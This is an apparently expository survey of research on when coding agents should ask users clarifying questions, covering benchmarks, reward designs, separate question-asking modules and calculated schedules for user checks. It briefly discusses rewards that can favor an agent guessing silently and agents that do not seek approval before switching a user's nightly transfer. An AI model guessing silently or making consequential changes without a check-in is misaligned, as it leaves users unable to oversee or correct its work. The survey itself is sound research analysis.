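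HiL-Bench excludes gaps that an agent could guess, so an agent trained only on its tasks doesn't practice another common decision, whether a default is good enough. For example, if a user doesn't say how many times to retry a failed connection, a sensible developer picks three and mentions it in the summary.

Like other simulated users, the ask tool is more convenient than a real person. It tells the agent when a question is irrelevant, which is a hint to drop the subject or be more specific. It also answers immediately, so the agent never has to wait and can't learn to combine two questions into one interruption. The tool would answer only one of them anyway.

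All the blockers call for clarification questions. The agent never has to show the user a draft or ask for permission, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model that has learned to ask about the rounding rule would also stop before switching the accountants' nightly transfer to the new export.

Researchers could check for needless questions without building new tasks, because they already have a version of every HiL-Bench task with all the answers supplied, which they used to measure success with full information. They could give the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3 32B the ask tool on these tasks and compare how often each asks for information it already has. The difference would show whether training had taught the model to recognize when information is missing or just to assume that it is.

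## Training an agent with simulated users who dislike needless questions

The reward in HiL-Bench encouraged a model to find every gap and penalized irrelevant questions only slightly. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, used a reward that also depends on how much effort the user needs to answer each question. They call their method PPP, for productive, proactive and personalized. After training, a model with 36 billion parameters asked about every vague coding request and rarely about precise ones. But it did no better at the coding tasks than a version trained only to succeed at them. Also, for most users, the reward doesn't depend on when the model asks.

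### Vague requests and 20 kinds of user

Sun and colleagues built an environment called UserVille from two existing benchmarks. The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench, but in most experiments the agent only has to find the functions that need changing. Its score is an F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. The research tasks come from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions for agents that search documents.

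A language model rewrote each request and kept at most one key detail. The average coding request shrank from 194 words to 11, and the average research question from 97 to 18. One of the original questions was about an author who worked in Nepal and the United States and published an article with eight others in 2021. The agent had to name the company in Nepal that employed the author as a biotechnologist. The vague version is "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

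GPT-5-Nano plays the user, who has the precise request and answers questions through an ask tool. Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences about questions. Some are for short questions, some for multiple choice, some for at least three questions, and one is for no questions. The researchers trained the agent on 12 of these preferences and kept the other eight for testing.

After answering a question, the simulated user rates the effort it took:

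- **Low:** the answer is in the precise request, so the user already had it in mind.
- **Medium:** the user can't or won't answer.
- **High:** the user has to go beyond the precise request, for example by reading documentation or code.

### How the reward adds up

The total reward for an attempt is the sum of three terms:

R = task success + effort term + preference term

The effort term is +0.05 if every question takes low effort. Otherwise, the model loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference term is +0.05 if the model fully respects the user's preference, and a penalty that varies with the preference if it doesn't. The training algorithm then clips the total to between 0 and 1.

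Suppose the billing agent's user wants it to try on its own first and ask only when it is stuck. Each question that breaks this rule carries a penalty of 0.1. In one attempt, the agent reads the code and then asks whether to round each line or only the total. In another, it asks three separate questions before opening a file. The user can easily answer the first, about the file format, but doesn't know the answer to the second and has to search the code to answer the third. In the table, a correct export scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

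| Attempt | Task | Effort | Preference | Sum | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code, asks one good question, succeeds | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Asks three careless questions first, succeeds | 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reads the code, asks one good question, fails | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The careless questions remove nearly all the agent's reward for a correct export, leaving it with the same reward as a failed export after one good question. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it would discourage the careless attempt even though the export was correct.

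Cutting off the total at 1 also means that the bonuses matter only when the agent falls short on the task or has a penalty to offset. An agent that guesses the rounding rule correctly without asking gets 1.00, the same as one that asked. At the low end, an agent that fails gets zero whether it asks one bad question or ten.

The definition of high effort creates a bigger problem for check-ins, because reviewing a draft almost always takes effort. The billing user discovered the problem with canceled invoices only by looking at a draft, so it wasn't in the original request. A question that leads to such a discovery would lower the agent's reward by 0.5. PPP therefore rewards questions about what the user already knows and discourages most approval requests.

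### Scores before and after training

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance. The table shows its scores on vague requests, averaged over all 20 preferences. The proactivity score depends on the most demanding question in each session. A session also counts as high-effort if the agent gets a vague task wrong without asking anything, because the user must then find and correct the mistake.

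| Measure | Coding, before | Coding, after | Research, before | Research, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 38.59 | 56.26 | 18.20 | 26.63 |
| Proactivity | 43.70 | 75.55 | 37.60 | 47.69 |
| Respect for preferences | 69.07 | 89.26 | 64.76 | 76.85 |

The six scores rose by an average of 16.7 points. This put their average 21.6 points above that of GPT-5, a much stronger model that is now old. The improvement was about twice as large on coding as on research.

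The model also became more selective about when to ask. On vague requests, the share of tasks where it asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100% for coding and from 51% to 85% for research, while the share on precise requests stayed low. Prompting alone rarely produced this selectivity on Ambig-SWE. But vague and precise requests are even easier to tell apart by length here than on Ambig-SWE, since the vague coding requests have only about 6% as many words as the precise ones.

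During training, the average number of questions per coding session rose from 0.5 to 1.2, mostly because the model asked more low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common, then rarer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model first learned to ask more questions and then to ask better ones.

### Rewarding task success alone

The researchers also trained versions of the model without some of the reward terms to find out what each one contributes. The version rewarded only for task success scored 56.77 on the coding tasks, slightly above the full method's 56.26. Its proactivity score was 42.45, almost the same as the untrained model's 43.70.

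The proactivity score dropped by only about one point, which weakens the idea that rewarding only the finished result teaches agents not to ask. A preliminary experiment suggests that it can have the opposite effect. Without bonuses or penalties for effort, the model asked an average of 4.65 questions, only about half of them good. The penalties reduced the average to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good, and adding the bonus raised it to 1.10, with 93% good.

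The training environment probably explains the difference from ordinary training. When a model trains on complete instructions with nobody to answer, asking a question can't help it succeed. In UserVille, requests lack information that a simulated user can supply, so an agent can earn more reward by asking, even if the reward doesn't score questions directly. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more just by changing the training tasks, but they seem to need the other reward terms to make agents ask considerately.

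Two models with nearly equal proactivity scores may behave in opposite ways, because an agent can score low either by failing silently or by asking demanding questions. Some simulated users also want at least three questions, so the preference term may have caused some of the extra questions in the preliminary experiment, if that experiment kept the term.

The comparison with the version trained on task success alone is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim that better interaction improves task success. The full method scored 33 points higher on proactivity but solved no more of the coding tasks. Sun and colleagues argue that agents trained without the effort term ask the user poor questions instead of dealing with the real obstacle, and that this can hurt their work, but it evidently didn't on coding. Nearly all of the 18-point improvement over the untrained model can come from rewarding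 success.

The agent still needs the user's answers. The paper reports a coding score of 64.50 with precise requests, but 44.11 when requests were vague and there was nobody to ask. Access to a user helped models only after training. An agent can get the missing facts with many annoying questions or a few easy ones. The effort term spares the user with almost no loss in task performance, which is valuable even if it doesn't raise the success rate. It does this partly by cutting useful questions, as the average number of good questions in the preliminary experiment fell from 2.39 to 1.02.

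Poor questions can do more damage when an agent has only one chance to ask. *Asking What Matters* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write one set of questions before another model tried to fix an issue. Training gave equal reward for questions that the issue didn't already answer, that weren't generic, that the user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information most strongly associated with success. With all four criteria, the agent solved 36.8% of 250 underspecified issues. When the researchers removed the reward for questions the user could answer, it solved 24.4%, hardly more than the 22.4% it solved without questions.

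That drop probably has other causes too, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and an agent that used questions from GPT-5 Nano, which were about as answerable, solved 29.6%. But the contrast with PPP makes sense, because a wasted question does more harm when a model has only one round of questions than when it can ask again.

### Harder tasks, other simulators and real users

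The model trained only to find functions also asked more questions on full coding repairs, a harder task. On 100 repairs with vague requests, its average number of questions rose from 0.10 before training to 1.8 after, and its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With precise requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. Both changes in success rate are small for 100 tasks, so the increase in questions is much better established than any effect on success.

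The researchers then replaced the simulated user with four other models. The coding score hardly changed, ranging from 54.66 with GPT-4o to 58.06 with GPT-5. The proactivity score ranged from 74.85 to 89.45, a spread nearly half as large as the gain from training. The agent was the same each time, but each simulator gave its own answers and rated its own effort. The proactivity score is therefore an uncertain guide to how much effort the agent would require from a real person.

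Sun and colleagues tested this with 33 people who had programming experience. The participants worked through 100 coding tasks with each of three anonymous agents. The table shows the main results.

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Seed-OSS-36B | 3.45 | 70% |
| PPP-trained model | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions, but often said the other agents asked too few. Since the trained model solved only one more problem in 100 than the untrained one, its higher rating is probably due to how it interacted with participants. GPT-5's similar rating suggests that people will also accept fewer questions from an agent that solves more problems.

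Real users also ran into problems that had rarely appeared in simulation. The model asked almost no high-effort questions during training, but with people it asked more of them than the other agents did. Some participants complained about generic, excessive or repeated questions, and about the agent going in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. These participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so ordinary users would probably be unable to answer even more often.

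### Preferences about when to ask

Three of the 12 preferences used in training concern the position of questions in the work.

| Name | What the user wants | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| only_begin | Questions only at the beginning | −1 if the agent asks after its first turn |
| ask_many | All questions in a single turn | −1 if the agent asks in more than one turn |
| first_try | The agent tries first and asks only about real obstacles | −0.1 for each question that breaks the rule |

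A penalty of 1 can cancel the whole reward for success. Suppose the billing agent has an "only_begin" user but discovers the two rounding rules at step 10. If it asks an easy question and succeeds, it gets 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. If it guesses, it has an even chance of succeeding, so it can expect about 0.5. Training on this reward favors guessing. That is reasonable if the user has gone home, though it would be better if the agent also mentioned the guess in its summary.

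The "only_begin" and "first_try" preferences require opposite behavior, and each describes what a particular user wants. A model trained on them can learn to follow an instruction about timing, but it doesn't learn to work out the best time to ask, because when a user has no preference, a late question earns as much reward as an early one, as in HiL-Bench.

The paper reports only averages over many preferences, so it doesn't show how well the model followed any of the three timing preferences. It also doesn't report where in the trajectory the model asked its questions. The eight preferences held back for testing all concern the form or content of questions, such as asking in Italian, in capital letters, without commas, or with a joke. One requires the agent to quote at least three lines from the code or a document, so it has to look something up before asking. None contains a new instruction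 about timing, such as "check with me before you change the database".

The best evidence on timing is a single example that the researchers chose. A user reports a confusing error when removing a column from a time-series table in Astropy. The agent spends 14 turns exploring the code and failing to reproduce the error, then asks which sequence of operations caused it. The user explains that the code had also changed the list of required columns, and the agent fixes the bug after 23 more turns.

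The model asked that question about 40% of the way through, after exploring but before making the fix, which is close to the ideal timing in the billing example. But one successful case can't show that the model usually asks at such a point, or that it learned to do so from training.

### Later training methods

Several training methods from 2026 are described as teaching models "when" to ask, but the word often means whether to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) trains models to answer questions about tables and text. The model gets a bonus of +0.3 if it asks for clarification at least once when a question is ambiguous, and −0.3 if it fails to ask then or asks when the question is clear. The bonus is the same whichever turn the model asks in. *IntentRL* (2026) trains research agents to ask clarifying questions before the research begins, so they don't have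 to choose a moment during the work.

Timing can also change as a side effect of training. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward each turn according to how much the reply changes what the agent does next. They compare the probability that the model gives to its next action with the reply and without it:

reward for a turn = average of [log P(next action with the reply) − log P(next action without it)]

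The average is over the tokens, or pieces of text, in the action. If a reply raises the probability of a one-token action from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the agent would have done the same thing anyway, the reward is zero.

On a set of conversational tasks such as travel planning, these rewards gradually became concentrated in the first few turns. The agents had learned to clarify before acting, although the reward doesn't explicitly depend on when they ask. In such tasks, missing information is usually missing from the start, so it makes sense to ask early. Long coding jobs could instead reward late questions. An answer at step 60 might raise the probability that the agent throws away its work from 0.01 to 0.9, and the same formula would then give a reward of log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. Kong and colleagues also reward success at the task, but an agent that recovers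 from the wasted work can still succeed.

*Learning to Ask* (2026) found a similar side effect in a small model that could call a larger one for advice. The researchers trained it only on whether to call, but it also began to call earlier on harder mathematics problems. Before training, the timing of its calls was almost unrelated to difficulty. The pattern was different on coding tasks, and calling another model doesn't interrupt a person as asking a user does.

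A reward can address timing more directly if it scores the decision to ask at each point in the work. *PACT* (2026) does this for household robots. At each decision point, the robot gets 1 for correctly staying silent, 1 − c for a necessary question, −c for an unnecessary one, and −1 for failing to ask when it should have, where c is the cost of asking. If p is the probability that a question is necessary, the expected rewards are:

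asking: p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c

staying silent: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Asking is better when p is greater than (1 + c)/3, which is 40% when c is 0.2. Unlike PPP's reward, this one can penalize delay, because the robot loses a point at every decision where it should have asked and didn't. Applying it to a coding agent would require labels showing which actions need a question first.

The closest equivalent for coding appears to be HiSentinel, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning When and How to Intervene*. They leave the coding agent unchanged and train a small second model to inspect each action before the agent carries it out. This model can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause the work to ask a person. To support intervening before the mistake, they cite an earlier analysis of 1,184 failed runs. Half had made the decisive error by step 7 and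 were beyond recovery around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

HiSentinel learns from labels rather than a reward. GPT-5.5 produced the labels from recorded coding sessions, using what happened after each action to judge whether stepping in at that point would have helped the agent finish the task. People then checked the proposed interventions and rejected about a quarter. A larger model that could see the later events helped train HiSentinel's small model, which has to decide without them.

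With HiSentinel, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder solved 33 of 100 coding tasks with missing details, up from 23. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 58 to 61. But Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose even more on 50 tasks with complete instructions, where it solved 22, up from 15. Those tasks needed little clarification, so much of the benefit probably comes from sending the agent back with advice rather than from pausing to ask the user.

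Hindsight also helps least with the pauses. They are rare in ordinary recordings, so Zhao and colleagues added examples from *SWE-chat* where a coding agent had stopped to ask its user something. They left these examples out when training the larger model, because the recordings continue after the user has already answered. HiSentinel therefore learns from them to pause where existing agents paused, whether or not that was the best moment.

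A stronger training signal would compare the same question at several points in a task. Gulati and colleagues did this with supplied answers and offered their results as targets for training agents to time their questions. Researchers could stop an agent at steps 10, 30 and 60 of the same task, give it the answer each time, and reward the model for asking where the answer saves the most work after subtracting a penalty for the interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) has a measure that could supply part of that penalty. It adds an extra penalty of 1 − v/10 to each question, where v rates how useful the answer should be at the moment the agent asks. A question about the file format might rate 3 before the agent has looked for an older export and 8 after it has looked and found none, so the extra penalty would fall from 0.7 to 0.2.

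## Giving the decision to ask to a separate module

Sun and colleagues trained one model both to do the work and to decide when to ask about it. Developers can instead give that decision to a second model, a separate phase of the run, or a formula. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried a second model in *Ask or Assume?*, where one agent writes code and another watches it to decide when to ask. With this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 41 more of 500 vague coding issues than when a single agent did both jobs.

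### One agent codes, another looks for gaps

The main agent explores the project and edits the code. Before each action, an intent agent reviews the proposed action and the record of the run so far. If the intent agent decides that important information is missing, it asks the user for clarification. Otherwise, the main agent goes ahead.

Suppose the billing agent has read the invoice page and the monthly report, and proposes a function that rounds every line. The intent agent can determine from the record that the code contains two rounding rules and that nobody has chosen between them. The billing agent has the same information, but it is focused on making the function work.

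The single agent had instructions to check for missing information at every turn and ask if it found any, so both set-ups checked repeatedly. Another agent had to question the user before doing anything else. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model.

| Set-up | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Vague issue, nobody to ask | 54.8% |
| Vague issue, single agent checks for gaps | 61.2% |
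| Vague issue, separate intent agent checks for gaps | 69.4% |
| Vague issue, agent must ask first | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

Missing details lowered the share of issues the agent resolved by 16 percentage points. The single agent recovered 40% of that loss, and the pair of agents recovered 91%. The difference between the two setups was almost the same with Kimi K2.6, an open model, which resolved 61.6% of the issues alone and 69.4% with an intent agent.

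### Which issues it asked about, and when

With Claude, the intent agent asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues, about three per issue, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the June revision of the paper. The pair resolved 76.9% of the other 156 issues without help. An agent with nobody to ask resolved 77.6% of the same issues, so staying silent hardly lowered the resolution rate.

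These percentages imply that, on the 344 issues where the intent agent asked questions, the pair resolved 227 (66%), while an agent with nobody to ask resolved 153 (44%). The intent agent therefore saved its questions for issues that were hard to solve without answers.

Kimi was less selective, asking on 87% of the issues at nearly nine questions each. It needed more than three times as many questions as Claude to reach the same success rate. Every issue in this comparison was vague, so the figures don't show how often either model would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

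In the article, the intent agent asked 41.8% of its questions early in the run, 43.4% in the middle and about 15% late. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, while 97.6% of the questions from the agent that had to ask first came early. The article doesn't define the three stages, but the single agent's later questions fit the idea that an agent that is also writing code notices a gap later than an observer would.

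Earlier questions may not explain the 41 extra issues, since the single agent may also have asked fewer or worse questions. Spreading questions over the run had no visible advantage over asking at the start, as the agent that had to ask first resolved five more issues than the pair. As in Ambig-SWE, the details were missing from the issue, so an agent had little to gain by reading the code before it asked. The intent agent's advantage over compulsory questions was that it asked the user nothing on 156 issues.

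The benefit over a single agent shrank when other researchers tested the design. In *CONTRA*, agents built on four models could ask up to five questions about each of 499 short programming problems, 80 of which were complete. The version with an intent agent asked 23.6% of the questions listed as necessary in the benchmark, up from 19.3% for a model that decided by itself. But only 33.0% of its questions were necessary, down from 41.6%. The combined F1 score rose only from 25.3% to 27.3%. All the questions came before any code was written, so the intent agent had no work to watch, and its advantage may come from watching.

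### A small model that only writes questions

An intent agent is an ordinary model given a special job. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, instead trained a small model, CLARITI, to write one set of questions before the coding starts, so CLARITI never chooses when to ask. A simulated user answers the questions, and the answers go to an unchanged coding agent based on Seed-OSS-36B.

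The researchers first worked out which information is worth asking for. They identified six kinds of missing information, such as error messages and steps to reproduce a fault, from experts' notes on 112 poorly specified issues. They then removed one to three of these kinds of information from complete issues and ran the coding agent on 700 shortened versions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

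To measure how much each of the six kinds of information affected success, they trained a model to predict success and calculated Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding one piece of information, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success with neither the error message nor the steps, 40% with only the message, 25% with only the steps, and 50% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 22.5 points. The steps add 5 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so their value is 7.5.

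Error information had the largest effect and received a weight of 0.34 in training. Details of how to implement the fix received 0.18, software versions 0.16, steps to reproduce the fault 0.14, expected behavior 0.11 and external references 0.07.

This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The values also show only how strongly each kind of information influenced the prediction, not in which direction. The paper is inconsistent about what people leave out: its table lists error information as missing from 65% of the poorly specified issues and expected behavior from 33%, but its text swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the information that matters most is also missing most often, which undercuts the paper's argument that what people leave out doesn't match what matters.

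Asking a question doesn't help if the user can't answer it, even when the answer would be valuable. The researchers therefore had GPT-5 compare questions with the complete and short versions of the issue. A question counts as answerable if only the complete version contains the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error report. Questions about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run, tended to be unanswerable.

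The complete issue only roughly approximates what a user knows. Like PPP's effort ratings, this standard penalizes questions that the user could answer only by looking at a draft.

### The reward and the results

CLARITI's reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

R = ¼ (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first three scores are the shares of questions that the issue doesn't already answer, that aren't generic or near-duplicates, and that the user can answer. Relevance averages the weights for the kinds of information requested. Training applies the scores in that order, and a set of questions that fails any stage gets a total reward of zero. If the issue already answers three of four questions, non-redundancy is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.5, so the set gets no reward. Without this rule, a model could raise its answerability score by asking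 about things the user had already written.

The reward doesn't include success at the coding task. Measuring that would have required a run of up to 30 turns for every set of questions, and the result wouldn't have shown which question helped.

The table gives the results on 250 vague issues.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues resolved | Average number of questions | Answerable | About error information |
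|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% | 10% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% | 26% |
| Nobody (complete issue) | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, so its main achievement is matching a much larger, though now old, model with 41% fewer questions. On a typical issue, about 1.1 of its three questions were answerable, compared with 1.9 of GPT-5's five, which supports the idea that it asked for more valuable information. Removing the relevance score from the reward lowered the success rate to 32.0%, which also supports this idea. Still, a user would be unable to answer nearly two of every three questions CLARITI asked, which is a lot for a model trained to ask answerable ones.

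CLARITI reads only the text of the issue, so it could ask the billing user about the file format but couldn't discover that the software contains two rounding rules. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble with gaps that require a deep understanding of the code, and that GPT-5 handles these better.

An earlier design, *Curiosity by Design* (2025), also asks its questions before writing code but splits the decision further. A classifier first judges whether a request is clear. If it isn't, a second model writes a question, and the assistant waits for the reply. CLARITI has no such classifier, but it sometimes asks nothing. On one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked nothing. The researchers think CLARITI's silence is probably a by-product of penalizing bad questions.

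Shapley weights rate a kind of information across hundreds of issues, so they can be wrong about a particular one. *CONTRA* tests each possible question on the task at hand. It generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree and the two answers lead to different results. In the invoice example, the rounding question would be kept because the two rules give totals a cent apart, but a question about what to call an internal variable would be dropped.

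With this check and its other filters, *CONTRA* reached an average F1 of 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the intent agent. The check also discards some necessary questions. Without it, the GPT-5-mini version asked 38.9% of the necessary questions instead of 34.6%, but only 28.0% of the questions it asked were necessary, down from 36.2%.

### A whole phase for questions

*SWE-Clar* makes the strongest case for asking first, because its agents can learn much more than CLARITI can before they start to code. Li and colleagues have the agent use each of the client's answers to decide what to read or ask next. They instruct it to ask focused questions based on what it has seen and to avoid a generic questionnaire. Coding then starts from a record of everything the agent read and heard.

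The same model does both jobs, so only the phases are separate. If the agent asks the client for the full specification, the client tells it to pick a specific part of the task to discuss.

The benefits were large for the two inexpensive models that the researchers tested under several conditions.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No client to ask | 6% | 5% |
| Questions during coding allowed | 26% | 13% |
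| All questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

When questions came first, the software passed every test in 67% of the 100 tasks with GPT-6 Astra, 63% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with Claude Fable 5.1.

These results depend partly on an unusually reliable client. A supervising model sent back about one in eight of the client's replies for revision, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right. A freelancer's real client has no supervisor checking their replies, and an agent that can't ask follow-up questions has no later chance to discover that an answer was wrong.

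The question phase leaves several kinds of gaps. The first is hidden requirements the agent hasn't asked about, and many of these typically remain when it stops asking questions. The coding instructions tell the agent to choose something reasonable for them. This probably explains much of the 26-point difference between Luna's results with its own questions and with complete requirements.

Other gaps appear only once the user has output to review. The billing agent could read the code in this phase, find both rounding rules, and ask which one to use. But the user wouldn't notice the problem with canceled invoices until the first export existed, and by then the agent could no longer ask about it. Nor could it request approval before switching the nightly transfer. *SWE-Clar* doesn't penalize an agent for being unable to ask later, because its clients know all their requirements in advance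 and never review a draft.

Finally, an agent can understand an answer and still write the wrong code. Each model correctly explained but failed to implement between 6% and 8% of all requirements. In one task, Luna correctly stated that malformed data should cause an error and that an empty history should give empty results. Its code then converted a malformed input into a valid empty list, so the error never appeared, and a better question phase wouldn't have prevented this.

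### What developers gain by separating the decision

Researchers can test a separate module without running the whole agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues scored CLARITI's questions directly, and Li and colleagues froze the record at the end of the question phase to test the agent's understanding apart from its code. When a single agent fails, researchers find it much harder to tell whether it didn't notice that information was missing, asked badly or ignored the answer.

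A module is also easier to replace. When Sun and colleagues retrained Seed-OSS-36B to ask better questions, it did slightly worse on full repairs when requests were precise. That drop may be chance, but CLARITI can't cause such a drop because it doesn't change the same model's weights. Developers who can't retrain a commercial model can still add a module alongside it. In their later work on commercial scaffolds, Trinh and colleagues also treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability of the whole system, no longer of the model alone.

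The evidence that a module works with any coder is more limited. *CONTRA* had the highest F1 with all four of its models, and the intent agent helped both Claude and Kimi. But each model filled every role in those tests, so none of them paired one model's questions with another model's code. CLARITI did work with a different model, but only one.

No study directly compares a separate module with a single model trained to ask. CLARITI's questions raised the success rate of Seed-OSS-36B on vague issues by about 14 points, and the training by Sun and colleagues raised it by about 7. But Sun and colleagues started with a model that could already ask questions, and the two experiments used different tasks and different simulated users, so CLARITI's larger gain isn't evidence that a separate module works better. *Ask or Assume?* makes a cleaner comparison, but its single agent was only prompted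 to check for gaps, and training might have eliminated the eight-point difference.

### What a separate module can't see

The main risk is that the module decides without the information the working agent has just found. How serious this is depends on the design.

| Design | What makes the decision | What it can see | When it can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITI | A small trained model | The request | Once, before coding |
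| *CONTRA* | A series of filters | The request and earlier answers | Before coding |
| *SWE-Clar* | The coding model, in its own phase | The request, the files and the client's answers | Before coding, without limit |
| *Ask or Assume?* | A second agent | The request and the record of the run | Throughout the run |
| PPP, by Sun and colleagues | The working model itself | Everything the agent sees | Throughout the run |

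The intent agent loses the least information because it reads the record of the run. HiSentinel, the small model that inspects a coding agent's actions, is in a similar position. The drawback is that a second model has to review the work repeatedly. Asking a single set of questions before coding avoids this.

Information can also get lost when the module passes the user's answer back to the coder. Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *AgentAsk*, trace many failures of multi-agent systems to the messages agents pass to one another, including those with missing data or corrupted content. If the billing user answers "round every line, except on credit notes" and the module passes on only the first half, the coder will round the lines on credit notes too, a mistake it would have avoided by asking the user directly.

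None of these studies measures how much a separate module misses because of what it can't see. *Ask or Assume?* found that separation helped overall, but that result combines the benefit of a dedicated observer with any loss of information between the two agents. *SWE-Clar* compared asking before coding with asking during it, but the same model decided whether to ask both times, so that comparison doesn't isolate the loss either.

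In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% from the request alone. A module that reads only the request could likewise find far fewer gaps in such tasks, however well its developers train it to write questions.

A direct test would vary only how much of the record the intent agent sees: the request alone, the record up to ten actions ago, or the full record. The tasks would need gaps that appear only in the code, as in HiL-Bench. If the intent agent missed many more gaps when its record stopped ten actions ago than when it had the full record, developers would have to let it follow the work closely or leave the decision to ask with the agent doing the work.

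## Scheduling confirmations by calculation

Most of the methods described so far depend on a model noticing that something is missing. A program can instead schedule the user's checks in advance, using estimates of how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they take to fix. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate such a schedule in *When Should Users Check?*. At each scheduled point, the agent asks the user to confirm the work so far. In their experiment, people finished tasks about 14% faster this way than with a single check at the end.

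### How eight people dealt with an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task, but only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. One also said they would rather do a job themselves than check every step.

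Participants usually went through the same four stages. They confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by checking the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to fix, and the agent redid everything from that step on.

Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five trials, participants failed to identify an existing error, sometimes because it was debatable, as with a hotel that cost a little more but had better transport. In two others, they fixed the file themselves because that was easier. The researchers built their model on the common pattern and left out these exceptions.

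### The expected time to a correct result

The model treats a job as a list of N steps, each with a known chance of success. After a mistake, every later state counts as wrong until the user steps in. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct final result is:

T[i,j] = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake is at step m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

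The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish the job once the user has verified step j. It equals the smallest T[j,k] over all possible next checks k. V(N) is zero because nothing is left to do.

- The first term is the time the user needs to judge the state after step j.
- The second covers the case where everything since the last check is right. Its probability is the product of the steps' success chances, and the job then continues from step j.
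- The third covers the cases where something is wrong. The first mistake is at step m if all the steps before it succeeded and step m failed.
- The brackets contain the cost of that mistake. The user inspects the steps one by one up to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The job then continues from step m−1, the last one known to be right, because the agent may also get the redone steps wrong.

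The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. When checks are further apart, the user confirms less often but has more to search through after a mistake, and the agent has more to redo.

### A five-step example

In the paper's example, the five steps have success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing a single step and redoing a single step each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time, which doesn't affect the best schedule because the user has to explain each mistake no matter when they find it.

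The calculation starts at the end. If the user has verified step 4, only step 5 remains, and the user has to check it. With a probability of 0.85 it is right and the job is done. Otherwise, the user spends one unit on diagnosis, the agent spends one on redoing the step, and they are back where they started:

T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T)

So 0.85T = 1.3, and T is about 1.53.

The program then moves back one step. If the user has verified step 3, checking after step 4 and again after step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while a single check after step 5 takes 2.39, so the program skips the check after step 4. Working backward through the whole job gives this plan:

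| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If all goes well, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The plan includes a check after step 3 only if the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. The paper's description of its chart seems to include a check after step 3 even when all goes well, apparently because the chart labels each row by the next step.

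The expected time is 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking after every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. There is a 51% chance that at least one of them is wrong, compared with a 35% chance for at least one of the last three. In a simulated job of 16 steps, Zhou and colleagues gave steps 6 to 9 a success chance of 0.75 and all the others at least 0.9, and the program placed its checks closer together in steps 6 to 9.

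### The test with 48 people

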